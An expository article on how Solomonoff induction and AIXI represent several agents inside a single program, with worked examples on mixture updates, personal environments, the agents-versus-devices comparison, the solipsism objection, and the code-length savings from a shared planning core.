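# How Solomonoff induction represents several agents, and where the representation falls short

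## What Solomonoff induction is and what counts as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It starts from every computer program that could be producing the sequence, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed the method in 1964. In 1978 he proved that its predictions converge on the correct probabilities for any source that a computer could simulate. No computer can run the method, but theorists study it because it gives them a fixed standard for judging real learners and makes informal ideas about simplicity and evidence mathematically precise.

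Much of what anyone observes depends on what other agents do, such as whether the car ahead brakes or a chess opponent moves a rook. Solomonoff induction has no dedicated component for modeling these agents. If it predicts them well, that is because some short program that fits the data contains something that works the way they do. How the method handles several agents therefore depends on how these programs work internally and which of them are short.

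### Programs and description length

The observations are a string of bits, $x = x_1x_2\ldots x_n$, and the learner repeatedly assigns a probability to the next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, regression and concept learning all reduce to predicting sequences, so this setup covers them too.

The programs run on a reference machine $U$, which is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can simulate any other computer given a description of it. Its programs and output are strings of bits. Sequence prediction usually uses a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right, without erasing any output. Such a machine can keep writing forever, which suits a history that keeps growing.

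The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a thousand nines has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A typical random string of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as extra input. If $x$ is a long, intricate passage repeated many times and $y$ contains one copy of the passage, then $K(x|y)$ is tiny even though $K(x)$ is large. A different reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two machines, though how much this constant matters is disputed.

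### Semimeasures

A hypothesis, written $\nu$, assigns to each finite string $x$ the probability $\nu(x)$ that the observations begin with $x$. For an ordinary probability measure the two possible continuations use up all of that probability, so $\nu(x) = \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$. Programs are less well behaved. One may halt after ten bits, or fall into a loop and never write an eleventh. The definition therefore asks only for

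$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1),$$

and a function that satisfies this is a *semimeasure*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. Let the empty string have probability 1 and every string of $n \ge 1$ bits have probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The strings "0" and "1" then get a quarter each. Half the probability has gone missing at the first step, and after that the semimeasure behaves like a fair coin.

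The definition has to include the defective programs because no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing output forever. Wyeth and Hutter write that the missing probability can be read either as a real chance that the sequence ends, which some authors have taken as an agent's chance of death, or as a defect in a predictor that has stopped predicting. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

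The semimeasure $\nu$ must also be *lower semicomputable*, meaning that some program can compute ever closer approximations to $\nu(x)$ from below, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. Semimeasures that meet this condition are exactly the output distributions of monotone machines given random input bits, so a hypothesis can be treated as a program, possibly one that tosses coins.

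### The mixture and a small update by hand

Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted sum over all these hypotheses:

$$M(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x), \qquad w(\nu) \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, and the weights $w(\nu)$ are the *universal prior*. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. Every hypothesis has positive weight. The weights add up to at most one because no program in the set used to define $K$ is the beginning of another. The predicted probability that bit $b$ follows $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. This equals the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability $w(\nu)\nu(x)/M(x)$.

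To see the arithmetic, suppose only three programs exist. Program A (2 bits long) prints zeros forever, program B (3 bits) tosses a fair coin for every bit, and program C (4 bits) prints 010101 and so on. Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Real programs for these jobs would be longer, but only the differences in length affect the predictions. The first three bits observed are 0, 1, 0.

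After the first 0, we multiply each weight by the probability its program assigned to a 0. A stays at 1/4, B drops to 1/16 and C stays at 1/16. Dividing by the total, 6/16, gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The later columns repeat the same calculation.

| | At the start | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: zeros (2 bits) | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fair coin (3 bits) | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
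| C: alternation (4 bits) | 1/7 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 | 6/7 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1/10 |

The 1 in second place eliminates A for good. C is one bit longer than B, so it starts with half of B's weight, and it draws level by correctly predicting one outcome that B treats as a coin toss. In the full theory too, a program can be one bit longer and keep the same weight for every bit of surprise that the extra code removes from the data.

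$M(x)$ can also be defined as the probability that the reference machine's output begins with $x$ when the machine is fed coin flips instead of a chosen program. A given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs dominate without an explicit preference for simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. This agreement applies to the predictions, but not to the weights of individual hypotheses. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses the coin-flip construction throughout and shows that a hypothesis with very many long encodings can have a large weight under it even if the hypothesis has no short description.

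Neither construction yields a computable function. A program can only approximate $M(x)$ from below. $M$ is therefore itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture.

### Dominance and the loss bound

Nearly every guarantee about Solomonoff induction comes from one line. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

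$$M(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every hypothesis } \nu \text{ and every string } x.$$

This property is *dominance*. To turn it into a statement about prediction, score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually occurred. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Over a whole string the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the string. Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality then gives

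$$\text{loss of } M \text{ on } x \;\le\; \text{loss of } \nu \text{ on } x \;+\; K(\nu).$$

So the learner's total extra loss, compared with using hypothesis $\nu$ from the start, is at most about $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the sequence runs. In the toy example, C predicted 010 perfectly and had zero loss. The mixture gave the three observed bits probabilities of 6/7, 1/4 and 5/6, for a total loss of 2.49 bits, within the bound of 4. If the alternation continued forever, the total would level off at 2.81 bits.

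Solomonoff's 1978 theorem bounds the gap between $M$'s probabilities and the true ones. If a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data, the expected sum of the squared gaps over all time is at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) links the two results by showing that this sum is never more than $\ln 2$ times the expected extra log loss in bits. Since the sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so $M$'s predictions converge to the true probabilities.

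The 1978 theorem assumes much more than the log-loss inequality does. It needs the true source to be among the hypotheses, so the source must be computable or at least lower semicomputable. Lang's version of the proof also requires the source to be a proper measure, so that the sequence cannot end. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that anyone who calls this assumption universal is committed to the claim that nature only ever produces computable sequences, and that this claim is hard to evaluate. The log-loss inequality holds on every individual sequence and for every $\nu$ in the class, whether or not any of them is true. If the true source is outside the class, the learner still predicts nearly as well as the best program in the class, though that program may not predict very well.

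The bound also limits the learner's total loss without limiting when that loss occurs. If $K(\mu)$ is a million bits, the learner may lose as much as it would by guessing a million bits blindly, and those losses can come late. For example, a source that prints zeros for ten years and then does something complicated can surprise the learner in year eleven as much as the source's complexity allows.

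### A hypothesis covers the whole sequence

In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program that assigns probabilities to the entire sequence of observations from the first bit onwards. An everyday hypothesis, such as that a driver is drunk, is about only part of the world. A program that prints ones forever and a program that prints a million ones and then zeros are separate hypotheses, but they agree on the first million bits, so both keep some weight after a million ones. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after $n$ ones in a row, $M$'s probability for a zero is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. The learner therefore assigns a slightly higher probability to a zero after a round number of ones, such as one million, than after an arbitrary number of similar size, because the round number has a shorter description.

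A hypothesis has to cover the whole of the learner's own sequence, so a program that simulates a universe down to the last particle predicts nothing until it also specifies which part of that universe the learner observes. Lang writes that the hypothesis has to simulate the observer's precise observations, and so contains a description of the universe together with the observer's location in time and space. Both parts add to the program's length in bits.

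The theory can represent statements about part of the world, which Rathmanner and Hutter call partial hypotheses. "All ravens are black" picks out the set of complete hypotheses under which no non-black raven ever appears, but it does not itself fix a probability for each string. Its probability is the combined weight of the hypotheses in that set. The test for whether a hypothesis belongs to the set can be simple in this case, because it can be stated in terms of the observations.

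Hypotheses about agents are harder to specify. Suppose the bits come from a camera over a table where two people play chess. One program that fits the footage might contain a board, the rules, two routines that choose moves and a camera angle. Another might contain a large table of pixel statistics in which no part corresponds to a player. In the formalism, each program is only a function $\nu$ with a weight, and the definition of $M$ has no terms for objects, people or the number of players. "There are two agents at the table" is a partial hypothesis, so computing its probability requires a test for which programs belong to it, which the theory does not supply.

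### From watching to acting

The predictor described so far is passive, meaning that its guesses have no effect on what comes next. Marcus Hutter extended the method to a learner that acts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003), the agent and the environment take turns. The agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. Hutter models the two as separate machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

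A hypothesis is now an environment: it assigns a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$ to the next percept, given the history $h$ and the latest action. Any other agents sit inside $\nu$ along with the furniture. A universal prior over all lower semicomputable environments gives a mixture $\xi$, just as before, and AIXI is the agent whose policy $\pi$ maximises expected reward under that mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

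where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. (Hutter's paper of 2003 uses a finite lifetime in place of discounting.) AIXI is uncomputable as well, and more severely so than $M$, which matters once the environment contains a second AIXI.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which take its actions as inputs but don't predict them, so the weights change only when a percept arrives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with universes. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to both halves of each turn, $\lambda(a_t \mid h)$ for the agent's own action and $\lambda(e_t \mid h, a_t)$ for the percept, and the learner updates its weights after each half. Suppose that two universes have equal weight, and that the agent goes left with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If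 the agent goes left, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 before any percept arrives.

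## How one program can describe several agents

In AIXI's hypotheses, every other agent is part of the environment. We can build such an environment by joining the agents' programs to a program for the world they act in, then dropping everything the observer doesn't see.

### Joining the programs

Suppose $N$ agents share a world. Agent $i$ has a policy $\pi^i$, which gives the probability of each action after each history $h^i$ of that agent's own actions and percepts. The world itself is a *multi-agent environment* $\bar\nu$. It takes the full history $\bar h$ and the latest actions of all the agents, and it gives the probability of each possible set of percepts, one for each agent. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, the agents all act at once, and then each receives a percept that may contain information about what the others did. Over $T$ rounds, a full history has probability

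$$P(\bar h_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi^i(a^i_t\mid h^i_{<t})\Big]\,\bar\nu(\bar e_t\mid \bar h_{<t},\bar a_t).$$

Each $\pi^i$ in this product depends only on $h^i$, so agents can react to each other only through their own percepts.

Agent $i$ sees a small part of the full history. To get the probabilities from its point of view, we add up all the full histories that agree with what it did and saw:

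$$\nu^i(e^i_t\mid h^i_{<t},a^i_t)=\frac{\text{total probability of full histories with } h^i_{<t},\,a^i_t,\,e^i_t}{\text{total probability of full histories with } h^i_{<t},\,a^i_t}.$$

Meulemans and colleagues call $\nu^i$ the agent's *personal environment*. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) had earlier defined the same object as the "subjective environment". Agent $i$'s policy contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the personal environment depends on the other agents' policies but not on agent $i$'s.

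For example, suppose an opponent holds a card that is high or low with equal probability. The opponent raises with probability 0.8 on a high card and 0.2 on a low one, and keeps the same card for the next round. To a player who can't see the card, the first raise has probability 0.5. After one raise, the probability of another is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^2 + 0.5\times 0.2^2}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.68.$$

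The probability went up, even though the opponent's policy hasn't changed, because a raise is evidence of a high card and the sum over hidden histories accounts for this.

The resulting environment can look nothing like an agent. Leike and colleagues use matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The other player's personal environment then pays 1 for tails in the first two rounds of each cycle and for heads in the third. A slot machine that paid out on the same three-step cycle would be exactly the same environment. As Leike and colleagues note, neither player knows at the start that the game is matching pennies or that another player exists.

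A program doesn't have to carry out the sums over hidden histories. It can run the other agents and the world in a loop, toss coins wherever they call for chance, and print only agent $i$'s percepts. Its output then has the probabilities of the personal environment automatically. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the same kind of composition: if the game and the opponents' policies are computable, a single Turing machine can simulate all of them from one player's perspective. The length of such a program is at most the sum of its parts:

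$$K(\nu^i)\;\le\; K(\bar\nu)+\sum_{j\ne i}K(\pi^j)+K(N,i)+c,$$

where $K(N,i)$ covers the number of agents and the choice of observer, and the constant $c$ covers the loop. Code that the agents share can bring the true length well below this limit. By the loss bound for Solomonoff induction, the right-hand side also limits the total extra loss of a learner that starts out knowing nothing about the other agents, as long as they are computable.

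This scheme also covers agents that learn. A policy is a function of the whole history, so a single policy with unchanging code can describe an opponent who plays badly for a hundred games and then improves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that convergence to the true probabilities doesn't require a stationary environment, so it still holds when the other agents are learning.

One way to set up a prior for this situation is to put weights on pairs of a game and a list of opponents' policies, which fixes the number of opponents in advance. Another, which Wyeth and colleagues also allow, is to put weights directly on subjective environments, without separating opponents from the rest of the world. Solomonoff induction works in the second way, so it weights a program with nine opponents by its length, just as it does a program with none.

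### Ten players of one game

In this example, a learner watches ten people play the same single-player game, one after another, on a grid with walls and coloured prizes. At each turn the player sees the whole board and moves one step up, down, left or right. A new random board appears whenever the player collects a prize. The players differ in which colours they want and in how carefully they play. Each makes 1,000 moves and then leaves, and none sees the others play. The learner sees every board and move and tries to predict the next move. It takes no part in the game, so the hypothesis has to include all ten policies.

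A program that guesses blindly among four moves uses 2 bits per move, or 20,000 bits for the whole record. Every program uses about the same number of bits for the new boards, so we can leave them out of the comparison. Programs that improve on guessing can work in very different ways.

A *physical simulation* contains the laws of physics and a starting state, runs until the room with the players exists, and then reads off the data that reach the learner. Players and prizes appear nowhere in its code and exist only as patterns in the simulated matter. The instructions for locating the learner's data can be short. Picking one location out of $n$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so doubling the length, width and height of the region adds only three bits. Accounting for chance events can take many more. If the laws are probabilistic, the program must either spell out the accidents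 that led to these ten people or leave them to coin tosses, which makes the learner's data less probable to the extent that they depend on those accidents. The shortest program may not have separate pieces of code for the world and the locating instructions.

A program made of *player models* contains the rules of the game, a planning routine, and a description of each player's goals and carelessness. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise computing time, so the planner can be a short piece of code that searches every line of play. The remaining surprise comes from players' mistakes and their choices between equally good moves. If a player has four legal moves, takes the single best one nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the average surprise is 0.63 bits per move.

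*Move statistics* are a table of how often each move follows each local pattern, such as a wall ahead or a red prize on the left. The table contains no players or goals. It takes few bits to write down, but it does not capture anything that depends on the layout of the whole board.

The following numbers are invented, except 0.6, which is the careless player's figure, rounded. Each total adds the bits of code to the bits of surprise, because an extra bit of either halves a program's weight.

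| | Code (bits) | Surprise per move (bits) | Total after 1,000 moves | Total after 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | about 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Move statistics | 500 | 1.2 | 1,700 | 12,500 |
| Player models | 2,300 | 0.6 | 2,900 | 8,300 |
| Physical simulation | 50,000 | 0.1 | 50,100 | 51,000 |

Blind guessing has the most weight for the first 625 moves, and then the move statistics do. The player models reach the same weight as the statistics after 3,000 moves, just as the third player leaves. Each move after that favors the player models by another 0.6 bits on average, so twenty moves later they have about 4,000 times the weight of the statistics. The learner's predictions change gradually over this stretch because they are a weighted average over all the programs.

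On this record the physical simulation does worse than guessing, because its program is longer than the 20,000 bits it would save by predicting all 10,000 moves perfectly. It would do better if the learner also saw the players' faces, the weather outside and years of other footage, because the same physical laws help to predict all of these, while the other two programs need new code for each new kind of data. So which program has the most weight depends on the length and variety of the observations as well as on what is really in the room.

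Mixed programs compete as well. One might model nine careful players by their goals and use a table for an erratic tenth.

### When a goal is shorter than a mechanism

Player models have the advantage over move statistics when a player's goals are easier to describe than the player's reactions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its mechanism, and the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

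They give three examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat can be described about equally simply as switching the heating on below a set temperature or as trying to keep the room near that temperature. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism mostly means listing a large number of arbitrary-looking weights, so it is simpler to describe the network as trying to win at Go.

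However, the goal of winning doesn't determine which of several good moves AlphaGo's network will choose, or which mistakes it will make, but its weights do. Encoding the weights takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits needed to encode what the goal doesn't predict grows with every game. On a long enough record, a program containing the weights will therefore need fewer bits in total. A goal is the better description when it is short, when the behaviour varies too much across situations for a small table to capture, and when the record is too short for the full mechanism's better predictions to make up for its length.

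Orseau and colleagues define a device as a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the history of inputs and outputs. They define an agent by a utility function and a model of the environment: it takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They average over all devices to get a mixture $M_d$ and over all agents to get $M_g$, and give the two equal weight:

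$$M_s=\tfrac12 M_d+\tfrac12 M_g,\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

To test this, they moved a triangle along various paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it (six types) and its own last move (four), giving 24 contexts. The device mixture learned the frequency of each move in each context as it went along. If the triangle always makes the same move in some context, their formula gives a total log loss of about 17 bits over the first 100 visits to that context, compared with 200 for guessing. The agent mixture contained four possible goals, one for each balloon, with the best moves toward each worked out in advance. The table gives the log loss of both mixtures in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

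| Path of the triangle | Device loss | Agent loss | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats between the two mixtures gives odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The calculation still favoured an agent on the slow route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by reacting to one cell at a time. For a triangle that followed the walls, it favoured the device description. A rule to turn whenever there is a wall ahead was enough to describe that triangle's behaviour, though someone might say that it wanted to avoid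 walls.

Orseau and colleagues had to let agents switch goals to handle the path with a change of direction. With one fixed goal, the agent loss was 92.1, and they would have classified the triangle as a device. Allowing a switch at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ reduced the loss to 30.3. If no switch ever happens, this allowance adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats to the loss. The learner in the ten-player example faces the same problem each time a new player sits down.

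The calculation gave the triangle that moved at random a 92% chance of being a device, but guessing uniformly would have lost only 138.6 nats, less than either mixture lost. The 92% therefore means only that the device mixture lost fewer nats than the other mixture by learning patterns that weren't there.

The experimenters chose these few paths themselves, and the set-up favors the agent description. The agent mixture has a map of the grid, a planner and a list of goals that includes the right ones, and none of this counts toward its description length. The devices can see only one cell ahead. The tests show that the comparison gives sensible answers when someone supplies both kinds of description, but not how short goal-based descriptions are when the planner's length counts too.

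Orseau and colleagues note that a Solomonoff mixture of devices already contains an interpreter for agents, which is code that turns a goal into behaviour. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, describing any agent as a device takes at most $c$ extra bits. Then $M_d\ge 2^{-c}M_g$, and no amount of observed behaviour can raise the odds in favour of an agent above $2^c$ to 1. Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't need a separate category of agents. Under the universal prior, a goal-directed description is one more program, and its length includes the planner. To get a sharper distinction, Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises computing time. The agent side is still not penalised for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate.

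### The charge of solipsism

A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction outputs only one observer's data. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the method gives zero probability to the existence of anything beyond the observer. It argues that all the probability goes to one-dimensional sequences in which each state has exactly one successor, and that these sequences cannot contain a world with other people.

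Commenters replied that the post confuses a model with the sequence it predicts. A program can contain general laws for a universe, 13.7 billion years of its history and one observer with particular sense organs, and still output only the signal from those organs. Such a program is long but has nonzero weight. One commenter described a program whose laws go on forever but which predicts that the data will soon stop, because the camera supplying them is about to break. That program models the camera as well as the data.

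The author answered that the larger world is then an optional addition that is not part of Solomonoff induction. The author added a note limiting the argument to deterministic computing. That restriction doesn't help because, as a commenter pointed out, deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines compute the same functions.

The commenters are right that the original charge fails, because the player models in the ten-player example output a single stream of data and still contain ten planners. The point about optional additions is better, because the formalism weights programs by their length and predictions, with no bonus for containing a world. A commenter conceded that some simpler program might predict the same data without modelling anything else, but suspected that a general model of the universe plus a fixed-size "you are here" would be close to the shortest. This is plausible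 for someone with a lifetime of varied experience, but nobody in the exchange proved it, and with the invented numbers above it is false for a learner that sees only 10,000 moves of one game. When the move statistics have the most weight, the top-weighted program has no part that represents the players, but the learner hasn't concluded that they don't exist.

*Law without law* (2017) deliberately starts from the solipsistic position. It treats universal induction as a law of nature rather than a method of prediction, so the observer's present state alone fixes the chances of what that observer will see next. The theory doesn't assume an external world, but the paper derives from it that observers will see what looks like one, with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. *Algorithmic Idealism*, a later non-technical account, describes this apparent embedding in a world as approximate. The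 result partly supports the commenters' suspicion, since an external world reappears even in a theory that starts without one. However, the result is asymptotic, so it applies to observers with very long histories and leaves open how many bits a learner must see before programs containing a world outweigh the rest.

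## When the shortest program reuses one model for many agents

A program that contains several agents can be much shorter if it describes their common features only once. But "reusing a model" can mean several things, and only one of them affects a program's weight.

### Three kinds of reuse

A program can contain a single copy of some code and run it for several agents. In the ten-player example, one planning routine might choose the moves of all ten players, taking each player's favourite colours and carelessness as inputs. If sharing code makes the program shorter, the universal prior gives it more weight, doubling the weight for each bit saved. Meulemans and colleagues formalise this sharing with program templates that have placeholders for subroutines. Two agents have a shared part if plugging the same subroutine into their templates produces both agents. If a hypothesis also generates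 the learner's own actions, the learner's policy can be built on the shared part too.

In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a complete program with its own weight, so the method doesn't keep the parts of a hypothesis that work and replace the others, as a meteorologist does when improving a weather model. Suppose two programs contain identical planners but different rules for how new boards appear. If the boards contradict one of the rules, the program with that rule loses its weight, and its copy of the planner is lost too because the planner has no separate weight. The other program keeps its own copy. Solomonoff induction also never adds a better planner to an existing hypothesis, because a program with that planner was in the mixture from the start.

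Solomonoff induction gives equal weight to two programs that are equally long and make the same predictions, even if one takes a million times longer to run. For example, one program might plan the best move for a board once, store the answer and look it up whenever another player faces the same board, while the other plans from scratch every time. Running time matters only for learners with limited computation.

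Sharing code between agents raises a program's prior weight only when the shared code is inside that program, and the increase depends on how many bits the agents' descriptions have in common.

### How many bits two descriptions have in common

Let $x$ and $y$ be two strings, such as the texts of two players' programs. $K(x,y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints both, and $x^*$ is the shortest program that prints $x$. The *chain rule* of Kolmogorov complexity is

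$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y\mid x^*) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below some fixed constant for all strings.

The left side can't be much larger than the right, because we can print both strings by running $x^*$, then running a program that turns $x^*$ into $y$, with a few bits of code to join them. Showing that no joint program does much better is harder. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, translates this into a statement about counting. Suppose the shortest program for the pair has $m$ bits. Fewer than $2^{m+1}$ pairs have descriptions that short. If $x$ appears in about $2^l$ of them, then $l$ bits are enough to pick $y$ from the list of $x$'s partners. At most $2^{m+1-l}$ strings can have that many partners, so about $m-l$ bits are enough to pick out $x$. Describing $x$ first and then $y$ therefore takes about $m$ bits in total, hardly more than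 the best joint description.

The counting argument gives the rule with a logarithmic error, because the description also has to state $m$ and $l$. Reducing the error to a constant requires conditioning on $x^*$ instead of $x$. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that $x^*$ contains more information than $x$. Running $x^*$ gives $x$, and its length is $K(x)$, which no algorithm can compute from $x$ alone. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) gives the error with plain $x$ as on the order of the logarithm of the complexity, which is about ten for descriptions of a thousand bits.

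The *algorithmic mutual information* of $x$ and $y$ is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

$$I(x;y) = K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y).$$

Substituting the chain rule for $K(x,y)$ gives

$$I(x;y) = K(y)-K(y\mid x^*)+O(1).$$

The saving from a joint description therefore equals the number of bits by which knowing one string shortens the description of the other. Either string can come first, because the order changes $K(x,y)$ by at most a constant. The saving is about zero for two unrelated strings and nearly $K(x)$ for two copies of the same string $x$. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets the saving as the number of bits the two descriptions can share.

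It is tempting to think of these shared bits as a piece of code that both agents use. Sometimes they are. If we cut two overlapping pieces from a long random string, their mutual information is about the length of the overlap, and the overlap is an actual string that we can read off either piece. But Shen gives an example where no such string exists. Take a plane whose coordinates come from a finite set of $2^n$ numbers with its own addition and multiplication. A random point on the plane takes $2n$ bits to describe, $n$ for each coordinate. A random line also takes about $2n$ bits, for its slope and intercept. If the point lies on the line, then the slope, the intercept and one coordinate determine everything, so the pair takes $3n$ bits and the saving is $n$. However, no string of $n$ bits can be worked out both from the point alone and from the line alone, even with a little help. Any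 string $z$ satisfies

$$C(z)\le 2\,C(z\mid \text{point})+2\,C(z\mid\text{line})+O(\log n),$$

where $C$ is a variant of $K$ that differs from it by at most a logarithmic amount. If $z$ is nearly free given the point and nearly free given the line, then it contains almost no information in the first place.

Suppose one agent's behaviour depends on a secret point and another agent's on a secret line through it. The shortest program for both saves $n$ bits by calculating one agent's last parameter from the other's, but the two agents have no sub-model in common. So a large shared sub-model always shortens the program, but a relation between agents that share no code can shorten it too. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) shows that two parties, each holding one string, can extract the mutual information by exchanging messages, but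 not by working separately.

### Ten players with a common core

For the ten players, suppose a full model of one player takes 1,050 bits. Of these, 1,000 are a planning core that is the same for everyone, and 50 describe the player's own goals and carelessness. Running the core with one player's settings takes 20 more bits of code. Then ten separate models take $10\times(1{,}000+50)=10{,}500$ bits, and a program that shares one core takes $1{,}000+10\times(50+20)=1{,}700$ bits. The shared-core program is 8,800 bits shorter, so its weight is $2^{8{,}800}$ times as large.

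The rules of the game and the code that brings in each new player might take another 600 bits. That brings the total to 2,300 bits, the length of the player-model program in the earlier comparison with move statistics. With ten separate planners, the program would be 11,100 bits long and would need about 17,700 moves to catch up with the statistics, but the record has only 10,000. So on this record, modelling the players as planners beats a table of move frequencies only because the players share a planner.

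Now suppose that the players have just 10 bits in common and 1,040 bits each of their own. Separate models still take 10,500 bits, but the shared version takes $10+10\times(1{,}040+20)=10{,}610$. It is longer because the calls to the core add 200 bits, while storing the core only once removes 90.

| Players | Common core (bits) | Own bits per player | Separate models | One shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
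| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10,500 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,040 | 10,500 | 10,610 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,100 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,070 |

In general, let there be $N$ agents with a common core of $c$ bits, $p$ bits each of their own, and $g$ bits for each call. Sharing gives a shorter program when

$$N(c+p) > c+N(p+g), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad (N-1)\,c > N g.$$

The bits specific to each agent cancel out, so the agents can differ by any amount if their common core is large enough. If each call takes 20 bits, the core must be more than 40 bits for two agents and more than 22 bits for ten. The threshold approaches 20 bits as the number of agents grows.

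All these figures are lengths of particular programs, so they are upper limits on $K$. A program of 1,700 bits describes the first group of players, so their complexity is at most 1,700 bits, not 10,500. An even shorter program might exist, for example if most of the players like red, because their 50-bit settings would then have something in common. $K$ isn't computable, so no general procedure can confirm that the shortest program contains any particular core. The break-even rule excludes ten copies of a large core, but the shortest program may still have no part that a reader would recognise as the planner.

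### What nine players reveal about the tenth

The program with ten planners and the program with one may give exactly the same probability to every possible record. If so, they are the same hypothesis $\nu$, and the shorter program determines its weight. Code length still affects the learner's predictions, because the learner doesn't know in advance what the tenth player will be like. After the first nine players, code length determines which tenth players are probable.

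One definition of $M$ uses coin flips as the program for a monotone machine. The machine reads its program from left to right, so it can leave the code for the tenth player unread until that player sits down. By then, the programs with most of the weight contain the right rules, the right core and the right settings for nine players. The next 70 bits are still coin flips, and with probability $2^{-70}$ they encode the tenth player's settings and the call to the core. The learner's extra loss on the tenth player, compared with knowing that player's model in advance, is therefore at most about 70 bits. Without the core, it could be as high as 1,050 bits.

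The tenth player's carelessness makes any predictor lose 0.6 bits per move, or 600 bits over 1,000 moves. The learner's total loss on the tenth player is therefore at most about 670 bits. A learner that had to discover a new planner for each player could lose 1,650 bits, so it would do better to predict from the move statistics and lose 1,200.

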